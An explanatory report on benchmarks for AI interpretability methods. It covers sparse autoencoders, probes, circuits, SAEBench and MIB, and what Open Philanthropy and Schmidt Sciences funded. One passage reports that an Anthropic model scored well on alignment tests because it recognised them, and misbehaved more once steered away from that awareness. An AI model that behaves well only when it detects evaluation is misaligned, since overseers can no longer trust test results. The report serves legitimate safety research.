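# Benchmarks for AI interpretability methods: what safety funders asked for and what the benchmarks measure

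## What interpretability methods do and why they are hard to score

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. Training adjusts the network's weights, which hold whatever it has learned, and a large language model has billions of them. An interpretability method is a procedure for getting an explanation out of these weights. Researchers have proposed many methods, but for years they had no agreed way to tell whether one was better than another. An interpretability benchmark is meant to provide one through a fixed set of tasks, models and scoring rules.

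Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. Developers mostly judge a model by what it does. They train it to give answers that people rate highly, then try to provoke it into misbehaving. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), argues that these measures can fail against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. White-box methods look inside the model, for example by examining the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and might reveal aims that its behaviour hides. Black-box methods, such as asking the model why it gave an answer, use only its inputs and outputs.

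### The main tools, applied to one sentence

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John". This wording comes from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task, called indirect object identification, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Researchers still use it, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives some of the reasons: the right answer is a single token, so success is easy to score, and a researcher can vary the names, places and objects in a controlled way.

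Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards. It has twelve layers, and at every token each layer computes a long list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and an MLP, a block that transforms the information at a single position. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total, and the model's prediction comes from that total after the last layer.

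Something in those numbers should represent "this name has already come up". Researchers call this a feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally influences the behaviour associated with it. In practice, most methods look for a direction in that space such that the further an activation points that way, the more strongly the concept is present. Single entries of the vector, called neurons, would be simpler to study, but many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

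To test whether the activation at the final word already contains the name Mary, a researcher can collect activations from thousands of similar sentences, label each one with the correct name and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is there, though the network may not be using it. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, warned applicants in 2025 that probes can often recover a feature even when the model has not learned to represent it, since a flexible enough classifier can compute the answer itself. One check is to retrain the probe on scrambled labels and measure how accurate it still is.

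Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, typically by adding or subtracting a direction that represents some concept. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic used steering in a real audit. Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, an improvement that turned out to reflect the model's skill at telling tests from ordinary use. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

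To train a probe, or to steer in this way, a researcher must already know which concept to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require this. An SAE is a small second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and is inactive on most inputs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents to compare in *SAEBench*. On the Mary sentence, a small fraction of these latents would be active at each word. The researcher, or more often another language model, then looks at other texts on which the same latent is active and proposes a label for it, such as "a name that has already occurred". These labels are guesses, which causes much of the difficulty in scoring.

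A researcher can use activation patching to test whether a particular attention head matters to the choice of Mary. She runs the model on the original sentence and on a second sentence with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave an apple to". She then reruns the original sentence, replacing the chosen head's activation with the one from the second run and letting the rest of the network compute as usual. If the preference for Mary over John collapses, the head was carrying information that the choice required. The choice of second sentence affects what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name with a random one changes the task under study, because the experiment then tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name rather than how it produces the right name in the first place.

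Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a refined version of this experiment and arrived at a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out the task. The circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

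### Why there is no answer key

A mathematics test for a language model has an answer key, so a short script can mark any number of answers, such as 38 for the sum of 13 and 25. The Mary task also has an undisputed answer, Mary, but reported scores for GPT-2 small differ. Wang and colleagues report that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, Mueller and colleagues report 92% accuracy on their own set, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%. All three used different sentences, and at least the first two also used different rules for counting a success.

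A benchmark of interpretability methods scores claims about a network, and checking those claims would require a true account of the network, which no one has. Karvonen and colleagues say that researchers use proxy metrics, which are easier to measure than the quantity that matters, because they lack true labels for a language model's internal features. Writing the labels by hand might not work either. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may represent concepts that people have no word for. They add that a direction that controls some behaviour, such as a model's refusal of harmful requests, may be only one of several structures that control it.

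Grammar can't supply the answer key, even for a sentence this simple, because it determines only what the model should output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the facts about the input that determine the right answer from whatever actually influenced the model's prediction, which may be a spurious correlation. For example, a network that always repeats the first name in the sentence would answer "Mary" here and appear to understand indirect objects. The correct explanation of that network is the shortcut, and a method that reported the grammatical rule would be wrong. If John came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", the network would incorrectly answer "John".

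The published circuit can't serve as the answer key either, although it is among the most thoroughly studied explanations in the field. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their account, yet when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Their circuit also failed the hardest test they set for it. If a new method picks out a 27th head, that head may be an error or something they missed.

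Without known correct answers to check against, the developers of each method have tended to choose their own measure of success. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers score SAEs on how sparse they are and how well they reconstruct activations, circuits on how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering directions on how far the behaviour shifts, even though all three are used to steer models. They also criticise hand-picked examples and missing comparisons with simple alternatives. So two papers can each report an advance without giving readers a way to rank them.

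### Four substitutes for the key

The easiest substitute is to score properties of the explanation itself. For an SAE, these include how few latents are active at once and how closely their sum matches the original activation, the two quantities that its training balances. Another is stability, which a researcher can test by training the same SAE twice from different random starting points and checking whether the two dictionaries agree. She can also test a label by checking whether a language model, given only the description "a name that has already occurred", can predict which new sentences will activate the latent. A computer can run all of these tests without supervision, which is a good part of the reason they are popular.

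Researchers can also train a small model to carry out an algorithm they have chosen, then test whether an interpretability method recovers it. Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for the Mary task, so they know which connections belong to the circuit and can count hits and false alarms. However, these models may be less realistic. The guidance on Coefficient Giving's site notes that one well-known collection of them assigns each step of the algorithm to its own component, which real networks need not do, so a method does not have to separate several computations inside one component.

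Interventions can test explanations of networks that nobody designed. An explanation implies predictions about how a network will behave when someone alters its internals, and activation patching can check them. If the 26 heads produce the preference for Mary, disabling all the other attention heads should leave that preference intact, and disabling the 26 should destroy it. This kind of agreement between explanation and behaviour is called faithfulness. The test is demanding but can still mislead. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name Mary to the output, other heads that don't normally copy it began to do so. An experimenter who looked only at the final answer could wrongly conclude that the original heads had never mattered much.

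Finally, one can test an explanation by checking whether it helps with a practical task, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, detecting a lie, or predicting what the model will do on a new input. Comparison with simpler methods is essential, since a prompt or an ordinary classifier may do the same task with less effort. *Pando* (2026) scores a method only by how much it improves predictions of a model's behaviour over black-box baselines.

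### Tidy, true or useful

A high score on one of these tests may mean that an explanation is tidy, that it accurately describes the network, or that it helps someone do something. People often assume that a tidy explanation will also be useful, but little evidence supports this.

Sparsity, reconstruction and readable labels mostly show that a method's output is tidy. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved their reconstruction scores, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the team could not say what a better but still imperfect score implied about what SAEs could do. Readable labels can also be false. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores commonly used for text descriptions of neurons by massively changing the concept labels and recomputing each score. Many of the scores did not change, so they cannot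 be measuring the accuracy of the description. This result gives some support to Barez and colleagues' fear that the field rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

Known answers and interventions help test whether an explanation is true, within the limits already described, but a true explanation may not be useful. The account of the Mary circuit is probably right in outline, but it is hard to think of anyone who needed it to get a name out of GPT-2 small. Barez and colleagues point out that finding a mechanism, and confirming by experiment that it causes a behaviour, does not automatically give reliable control over that behaviour. The organisers of the *Martian Interpretability Challenge* criticise current work for offering just-so stories that nobody has shown to hold beyond narrow test conditions and, separately, for producing few tools that engineers rely on.

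A method can also be useful without accurately describing the network. For example, a probe might detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training, from signs in the activations even if the model itself has no internal representation of being under attack. Such a probe would be worthless as an account of the model's computation. The guidance on Coefficient Giving's site therefore excludes such work from its research area on finding features, though the work may still qualify under practical applications and probes.

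Safety funders ultimately want interpretability methods to be useful, though they will also pay for research into whether explanations are true and, sometimes, whether they are tidy. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited benchmarks for intermediate progress but gave higher priority to white-box methods that achieve something on realistic tasks. A year later, Schmidt Sciences asked for tools that detect or reduce deceptive behaviour better than baselines with no access to a model's weights.

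## What the funders asked for and what their money paid for

Open Philanthropy launched a request for proposals in technical AI safety in February 2025. It planned to give out roughly $40 million over the next five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough, and described the request as partly an experiment to gauge demand (Open Philanthropy, 2025). The $40 million covered 21 research areas, including interpretability benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much benchmarks received. Grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy had also asked for interpretability research in a 2021 call for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems.

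Open Philanthropy made the request because of two worries. It thought that AI systems might soon do much of the work of human experts while pursuing goals that nobody gave them, and that later systems might become so capable that today's safety techniques stop working. It argued that to trust those later systems, people would need a reliable way to predict how a model will act in new settings. One route was to make the internal structure of models easier for people to understand. A benchmark can help with prediction only indirectly. It has to lead researchers to better interpretability methods, and those methods have to reveal enough about a model for people to predict what it will do.

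### The entry on benchmarks

Open Philanthropy starred its favourite research areas and marked with a dagger those where it would set a high bar. It advised anyone choosing between several areas to pick a starred one. Eight areas had a star, three had a dagger, and interpretability benchmarks were among the ten with neither. Of the seven areas on model transparency, only practical applications of white-box techniques had a star. The ranking is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Open Philanthropy acknowledged favouring areas its own evaluators knew.

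The entry takes up a few paragraphs of *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy's detailed guide for applicants. Open Philanthropy begins by saying that interpretability has suffered because researchers don't agree on how to measure progress or on how much evidence a claim about a model's internal computation needs. Two researchers might agree on a formula for scoring circuits, and so agree which of two methods did better on the Mary sentence, yet still disagree about whether either circuit is good enough to believe. A benchmark directly addresses the disagreement about measurement. It helps with the disagreement about evidence only if someone also argues for a pass mark, which Open Philanthropy does not ask for in the entry.

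Open Philanthropy wrote that similar debates about how capable AI models were becoming had led to high-quality benchmarks, which gave researchers a standard measure of progress and a clear target. It hoped that interpretability benchmarks would likewise measure and catalyse "intermediate progress in understanding model internals". This progress would be intermediate because a method could do well on such a benchmark long before it was ready to use on a real safety problem.

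The guide suggests two kinds of project. An applicant could argue for an intermediate goal for interpretability research, drawn from theory or a practical application, and then turn it into a benchmark. For example, RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues later built into SAEBench, tests whether a method can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while the model still gives French as the language spoken there. Someone proposing such a test would have to explain why this separation matters. They could argue that a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model does not want to damage everything stored near it.

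The other kind of project was a collection of networks that carry out known algorithms, which a method must then recover. InterpBench was already such a collection, but Open Philanthropy asked for a more realistic one. It wanted builders to constrain the training as little as possible and leave much of the structure "up to the model". It also wanted algorithms closer to those that real networks might use, and suggested training one model to carry out many algorithms at once. It explained that a benchmark can reinforce the assumptions behind the most popular methods, as InterpBench may do by giving each step of an algorithm its own component.

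### Would benchmarks speed the field up?

The argument for funding benchmarks holds only if disagreement about measurement is slowing interpretability down, standard benchmarks solved a similar problem in capabilities research, and interpretability has intermediate goals worth turning into targets.

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two different properties of a circuit. Suppose one attention head makes the model less likely to give the right answer, "Mary". Researchers who score a circuit on how well it supports the right answer should leave this head out. Those who want the circuit to contain every component that affects the answer, in either direction, should keep it in. Two papers can therefore both claim a faithful circuit for the same task and disagree about what belongs in it. Mueller and colleagues also report that some studies choose the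 components by one standard and score the resulting circuit by the other.

It is harder to show that this disagreement has slowed research. Open Philanthropy cited several critical papers as evidence of the lack of consensus, but it did not estimate how much progress had suffered. Its diagnosis does not fit research on SAEs well, because people working on SAEs largely did agree on a measure. Karvonen and colleagues write that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction dominated the development of new SAEs and was usually the main result in each paper. They consider a good score on it necessary but not sufficient. One SAE design they tested scored slightly worse than other designs on this measure but was substantially better at keeping separate concepts apart, so a researcher who followed the consensus might have rejected it. The problem in SAE research was that people agreed on a convenient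 measure, and they could repeat the mistake with a new benchmark if they adopted it for its convenience.

The first results from MIB also count against a strong version of the claim. Mueller and colleagues compared existing methods and concluded that the field had made real progress, which means researchers made that progress without a common standard. A weaker version is more plausible: without shared tests, researchers cannot easily tell which of their advances are real, so they may keep building on the wrong ones.

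That weaker claim is enough to justify some spending on benchmarks, though it promises less than the original.

The comparison with capabilities research also has problems, because Open Philanthropy offered no evidence that benchmarks had settled the debates about capabilities. Its other grantmaking at the time suggests that it did not think they had. The published outline of its separate request on improving capability evaluations lists construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim, among the necessary criteria for a new benchmark. The outline also includes a topic on how evaluation results may be misleading. The entry on interpretability benchmarks has no comparable list of criteria, even though these benchmarks arguably have a greater need for one.

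They need it more because they usually have no known correct answers to check against, so an SAE's reconstruction score can rise without anyone learning anything true about the network. The analogy therefore works best for benchmarks with something definite to get right, such as a planted algorithm or a practical task, and worst for proxy metrics.

Open Philanthropy left applicants to argue for their own intermediate goals. This was sensible, since researchers who build benchmarks choose quite different goals. Mueller and colleagues write that a benchmark amounts to a claim about what a field should consider important. Their own claim is that methods should locate the parts of a network responsible for a task or concept, and confirm the location by intervening. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure a range of properties that they think SAE users care about. They decline to combine these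 measurements into a single score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

How well a method performs can depend on the goal it is tested against. Karvonen and colleagues found that a classifier given a few SAE latents detects labelled concepts better than one given the same number of raw entries from the activation. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents were no better than raw entries for isolating the variables a model uses to carry out a task. Both results can be correct, because detecting a concept is different from locating a cause. Someone deciding whether to invest in SAEs would need to know which matters more for safety, and neither score measures that. Interpretability has plenty of intermediate goals but lacks evidence about which of them contribute to safety.

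### Recommending a benchmark while warning against the climb

The guide's section on finding features shows that Open Philanthropy was uneasy about benchmarks as targets. It asked applicants with a new technique to compare it with existing ones on whichever SAEBench tests suited it. It also warned about hill-climbing, which means making small changes to an existing method and keeping those that raise an established score. Open Philanthropy said that, other things being equal, it would rather fund techniques that differ substantially from existing ones. It worried that researchers would concentrate too much on a small part of what they could be studying.

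The two pieces of advice are compatible if researchers develop a method for independent reasons and then run the benchmark as a check. They are harder to reconcile with the entry on benchmarks, which lists setting targets for future work as one attraction of capability benchmarks. Researchers generally pursue a target by trying to raise their score. A benchmark would not speed up progress much without that effort, but if everyone joined in, the result might be the small variations on SAEs that Open Philanthropy hoped to avoid.

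SAEBench compares SAEs, and several of its tests assume a dictionary of latents. A researcher who followed Open Philanthropy's preference and tried to decompose a model's weights, which the guide also suggests, could probably use fewer of the tests. The benchmark would therefore be most informative about the modest changes to SAEs that the funder least wanted to support. Open Philanthropy allowed for this by asking only for suitable tests, but the more original proposals still lack a standard comparison.

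Benchmark builders can reduce the danger somewhat. Mueller and colleagues picked two of their four tasks because interpretability researchers had already studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not. They point out that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to optimizing for a narrow set of examples. They also keep a private test set, so that researchers can't tune a method to the examples that decide its official score. These precautions make it harder to get a high score by overfitting, but they don't improve the underlying goal.

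Open Philanthropy used a different safeguard in its starred area on applications. To be eligible, a project had to compare the strongest available white-box and black-box methods on its chosen task. Open Philanthropy's stated reason was that people had found few cases in which interpretability methods did better than black-box ones. The guide describes two comparisons of the kind Open Philanthropy wanted to see, although the white-box method outperformed the black-box one in neither. In the first, steering a model with SAE latents to reduce its bias did not work better than careful prompting. The second compared ways to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. A black-box method that deliberately samples the inputs most likely to cause the output, then corrects for having done so, beat a method that extrapolated from the model's activations.

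Open Philanthropy noted that a combination of white-box and black-box methods might beat either one separately, so the rule did not require a white-box method to win alone. It made the same allowance for probes, since a probe that misses more lies than a prompted language model could still be worth having if it catches some that the language model misses. For a fair comparison, according to the guide, a researcher with plenty of labelled examples should test her probe against a version of the model fine-tuned on those labels. If labels are scarce, a model prompted to act as a classifier may be the right comparison.

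The entry on benchmarks contains no such rule. Under it, Open Philanthropy could have funded a benchmark that ranked interpretability methods against one another without checking whether a simple prompt beat them all. That is defensible for measuring intermediate progress, since an immature method may lose to prompting for years and still be improving. But in the starred area, Open Philanthropy asked, where feasible, for success measures that other people could turn into reproducible benchmarks. A benchmark based on one of these measures would start from a task that somebody wanted done and include a black-box score to beat.

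### Schmidt Sciences' two calls in 2026

The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences made the black-box comparison central to its own call on interpretability, which UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) announced to science faculty there in late March 2026. Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years, and said it might invest much more if it saw signs of meaningful progress. Tools for detecting or reducing deception had to work in realistic cases beyond the usual academic benchmarks. They also had to beat black-box baselines because, in the funder's view, only that would prove that understanding a model's internals was of some benefit.

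Schmidt Sciences would not fund research on new SAE training objectives unless the researchers also measured the effect on monitoring or steering. Much of the work that Karvonen and colleagues describe, in which a new SAE improves reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, would fail this condition. The call invited evaluations as well as methods, if they advanced the understanding of deceptive behaviour. It also welcomed some negative results, such as showing where ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats any steering method inspired by interpretability, which would be useful to know before spending a larger sum.

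Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. This definition makes white-box tools attractive but difficult to score, because marking a detector's answer right or wrong requires already knowing what the model internally represents, which is what the detector is meant to find out.

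The organisation has tried to get around this by paying one group of researchers to produce the test cases and another to solve them. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a blinded contest in which the detecting teams do not know which deceptive behaviours they are looking for. For a related competition on lie detection, Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* offered each selected team a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 of computing to build datasets of lies told by language models. Teams that delivered what they had agreed to could receive another $15,000. These sums are small compared with the research grants, but they pay directly for benchmark data.

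The second call, on the science of trustworthy AI, was broader and covered the risks of frontier AI systems generally. It also offered more money, with one tier of grants up to $1 million and another from $1 million to $5 million or more. Schmidt Sciences (2026) lists common reasons why proposals fail to compete, including suggesting a tool, benchmark or evaluation "without a credible validity argument". This is a warning about how reviewers will judge a proposal, not a formal condition of eligibility, but applicants with a new benchmark have good reason to address it.

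The accompanying agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), explains what such an argument should cover. An evaluation should measure a meaningful safety property (construct validity), predict how a system behaves in deployment (predictive validity), and remain informative when people optimise for it, which Schmidt Sciences compares to resisting "teaching to the test". These standards were written mainly for evaluations of AI systems, but they also apply to benchmarks of interpretability methods with little change.

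In one test, a language model uses an SAE label to predict where the latent will be active. The test's construct validity depends on whether success shows that the label is right or only that it is close enough to guess from. Its predictive validity depends on whether an SAE with better labels also helps an investigator find a flaw in a model she has not seen before. To test robustness, one could train SAEs to score well on the label test and check whether the investigator's results also improve.

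Open Philanthropy's 2025 entry overlaps with some of these standards. Applicants have to argue for an intermediate goal, which takes them part of the way to an argument for construct validity, and the preference for realistic networks serves a similar purpose. The warning about hill-climbing, in another part of the guide, concerns what happens when people optimise for a score. Nothing in the entry corresponds to predictive validity, so an applicant could satisfy every suggestion in it without presenting evidence that a high score predicts success on a safety problem.

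The emphasis changed between the 2025 and 2026 funding documents. In 2025 a researcher could apply for money to measure intermediate progress for its own sake. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 interpretability call offered no money for that unless the project bore directly on deception. This doesn't show that funders lost faith in benchmarks, because the documents come from different organisations and Open Philanthropy already required black-box comparisons in the area it preferred.

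### Which benchmarks the money paid for

An acknowledgement in a paper is the best public evidence that a funder paid for a benchmark, though a grant description that names the project would also be enough. Dates can only rule out a connection, since a grant can't pay for work that was finished before anyone applied for the money.

Open Philanthropy helped pay for SAEBench, a major interpretability benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge its grant but don't give the amount, and the acknowledgement can't show whether they would have built the benchmark without the money. They did the work in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains researchers in AI safety. Adam Karvonen, one of the two lead authors, also received a computing grant from the company Lambda.

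SAEBench was not a result of the 2025 request, however, because it was available before anyone could have applied. Open Philanthropy had already supported the benchmark, and recommended it to applicants in the guide that accompanied the request.

Open Philanthropy's request can't have prompted the work on MIB, which appeared in April 2025, the month ordinary applications closed. Open Philanthropy expected to take up to two weeks to answer an expression of interest, and about two more months to decide on a full proposal. Even a team that applied on the first day was unlikely to have a decision by the end of April. By then, Mueller and 22 co-authors had already assembled their datasets, built two public leaderboards and tested a range of existing methods.

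Open Philanthropy had older connections with several of the authors. Thirteen of the 23 list an affiliation with Northeastern University (where David Bau works), the Technion in Israel (where Yonatan Belinkov works), or Atticus Geiger's research group. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists Bau and Belinkov in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) among the recipients of a large round of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023) then announced a joint award to the two professors for work on tracing and controlling what language models know.

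Bau's laboratory received further support. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records a grant for a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks, who later moved to Anthropic and helped design SAEBench. Open Philanthropy (2024) describes a larger grant for Bau's research on language models. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), an entry in an independent database, dates that grant to May 2024.

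| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Bau and Belinkov, among 24 named recipients | $16,604,737 for the whole round | Good Ventures |
| Apparently November 2022 | Northeastern, for Bau's research on interpreting language models | $562,128 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Announced January 2023 | Belinkov and Bau, for interpretable control of AI | Not announced | Technion |
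| September 2023 | Northeastern, for Marks's position in Bau's laboratory | $116,072 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | Northeastern, for Bau's research on interpreting language models | $1,095,017 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | Geiger's group, for research, course materials and mentoring | $737,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy |

The four grants with individually published amounts total about $2.5 million. These groups also received shares of the 2022 round, so their true total is higher. The award the Technion announced may overlap with the Northeastern grant from a few months earlier, so adding them could count the same money twice. It is unclear whether Geiger's grant came before or after MIB.

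None of these grant descriptions mentions MIB or any other benchmark. Open Philanthropy paid for interpretability research in laboratories whose members later built one, and some of the money plausibly supported people while they worked on it. But the descriptions don't establish that Open Philanthropy paid for MIB, because laboratories usually have several funders, and a grant for research on interpreting language models could have gone entirely to other projects.

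It is unclear whether another grant resulted from the 2025 request. According to a record on Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $743,500 to Stanford University in April 2025 for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts. Potts is one of the researchers behind RAVEL, and the date falls within the five months in which Open Philanthropy planned to spend its $40 million. But the grant's description mentions neither benchmarks nor the request, while some of the funder's other descriptions do name the request that led to a grant. For example, Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* attributes a grant of $2,725,000 to a request for proposals on AI governance. The omission in the Stanford record is therefore slight evidence against a connection.

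No public record described here links an interpretability benchmark to the 2025 request, but the request may still have produced one. A grant description need not name the request behind it. Open Philanthropy also expected projects to last between six months and two years, so a team funded in the summer of 2025 could still be working in the summer of 2027.

Schmidt Sciences' research grants are more recent still. Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants to both calls in the summer of 2026, for projects lasting at least a year. Those grants therefore can't have paid for SAEBench, MIB or any other benchmark finished by that summer.

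## Reconstruction, sparsity and the SAEBench suite

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, with help from Open Philanthropy, because they thought researchers relied too heavily on reconstruction and sparsity when comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Training optimises the same two quantities, so a new design can score better on them without being more useful.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x, which in Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B is a vector of 2,304 numbers, and computes a strength for every latent in the dictionary, turning negative values into zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector, to produce the reconstruction x̂. In the basic design, training adjusts both halves to minimise

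‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where h is the list of strengths. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, an SAE with 65,000 latents could rebuild a vector of 2,304 numbers in endlessly many ways, and its latents would have no particular reason to match concepts. The penalty pushes the SAE towards using few latents for each activation, on the assumption that only a few concepts are present at any one word.

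L0 is the number of latents active at once. If two latents have strengths of 3 and 0.5 and the rest are zero, L0 is 2, while the sum in the penalty is 3.5. Training uses the sum because small adjustments can lower it gradually, whereas reducing 0.5 to 0.4 leaves L0 at 2. But an SAE can also lower the sum by shrinking every strength, which makes concepts look weaker than they are. Some newer designs control L0 directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest strengths across a batch of inputs, so that L0 averages k per input.

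Squared error gives the same weight to every part of the activation, although some parts matter much more to the model's predictions. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and measure its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss-recovered score is

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

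where H_orig is the loss of the intact model, H* the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ the loss when the researcher replaces the activation with zeros. A score of 1 means that the substitution cost nothing, and a score of 0 means that the reconstruction was no better than zeros.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, zeroing the activation raises it to 12.0, and the reconstruction gives 3.45. The score is (3.45 − 12) / (3 − 12), or 0.95, which is close to perfect. But the typical probability the model gives the right token has fallen from about 5.0% to about 3.2%, a drop of more than a third. The score is still high because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 6.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 0.85.

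### How an SAE can score well and explain little

Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It could have a separate latent for every activation the model might produce, and so could reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent. No real SAE could beat it on reconstruction or sparsity. Yet its dictionary would only be a list of everything the model can compute. The sentence about Mary and John would activate one latent, the same sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary" would activate another, and nothing would show that the two sentences have anything in common.

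Real SAEs are finite, but they have a milder version of the problem, called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues explain it using an SAE that has learned one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the general latent off. The reconstruction is just as good and L0 falls by one, so training favours the change.

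The general latent now misses some of the cases it should cover. It might be active on 95% of the words that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%, and a researcher who looked at the texts that activate it most strongly would never notice. If someone used a latent labelled "mentions a pathogen" to flag risky requests, it might miss those that name one well-known pathogen, because a more specific latent had absorbed the concept.

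SAEBench measures absorption with first letters because a word's first letter is easy to check. For each letter, the benchmark trains a probe on the model's activations and treats the probe's direction as the true direction for that letter. It then finds the latents that best detect the letter. When these main latents supply less of the direction than a word's activation contains, it measures how much other latents supply. If the main latents supply 0.2 units on the word "short" and others supply 0.6, the absorption score for that word is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. SAEBench averages the scores over words and reports one minus the result, so higher is better.

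Even this measure can mislead. In the beta version of SAEBench, from December 2024, the basic SAE design seemed to have less absorption than its successors. Karvonen and colleagues then improved how they trained it and found that it had the most absorption of all. They believe the original SAEs looked good because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never activated.

### The eight metrics

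SAEBench contains eight metrics, which Karvonen and colleagues group under four capabilities that they think a good SAE should have.

| Capability | Metric | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | A language model can tell from a latent's label which texts will activate it |
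| Concept detection | Sparse probing | One latent, or a few, is enough to detect a labelled concept |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | The latents for a letter respond to every word that starts with it |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Editing latents changes one fact about a city or person and leaves the others alone |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zeroing a few latents removes an unwanted bias from a classifier |
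| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroing the latents for one concept damages only that concept's classifier |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppressing a few latents removes hazardous knowledge and spares the rest |

In SAEBench's automated interpretability test, the language model GPT-4o mini reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. In a second call, the model receives the description and 14 new texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent. Four of the texts do, and the other ten are random. Most latents are inactive on most texts, so the random texts rarely activate the latent. A model that rejected all 14 texts would therefore be right about 71% of the time, so a score such as 0.84 is less impressive than it looks. SAEBench repeats the test for 1,000 latents of each SAE.

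Sparse probing uses concepts that people have already labelled, such as whether a short biography describes a nurse. The benchmark runs 4,000 labelled texts through the model and the SAE and averages each latent's strength over each text. It picks the latent whose average differs most between the biographies of nurses and the others, trains a simple classifier on that latent alone, and measures its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. A high score means the SAE has learned something close to a "nurse" latent, even though its training used no labels. SAEBench repeats this for 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which also cover product reviews, news topics, human languages and programming languages. It also tests classifiers that use two or five latents, but Karvonen and colleagues focus on the single-latent results because a one-to-one match is easiest for a person to use.

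A latent can track a concept without influencing how the model uses it. RAVEL tests for this influence by trying to change one fact at a time, such as making the model place Paris in Japan. The benchmark encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and trains a mask that selects which of Paris's latent activations to replace with Tokyo's. It then decodes the edited latents and puts the result back into the model. The cause score measures how often the targeted fact changes as intended, the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. The test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the field, gender and country of birth of Nobel Prize winners.

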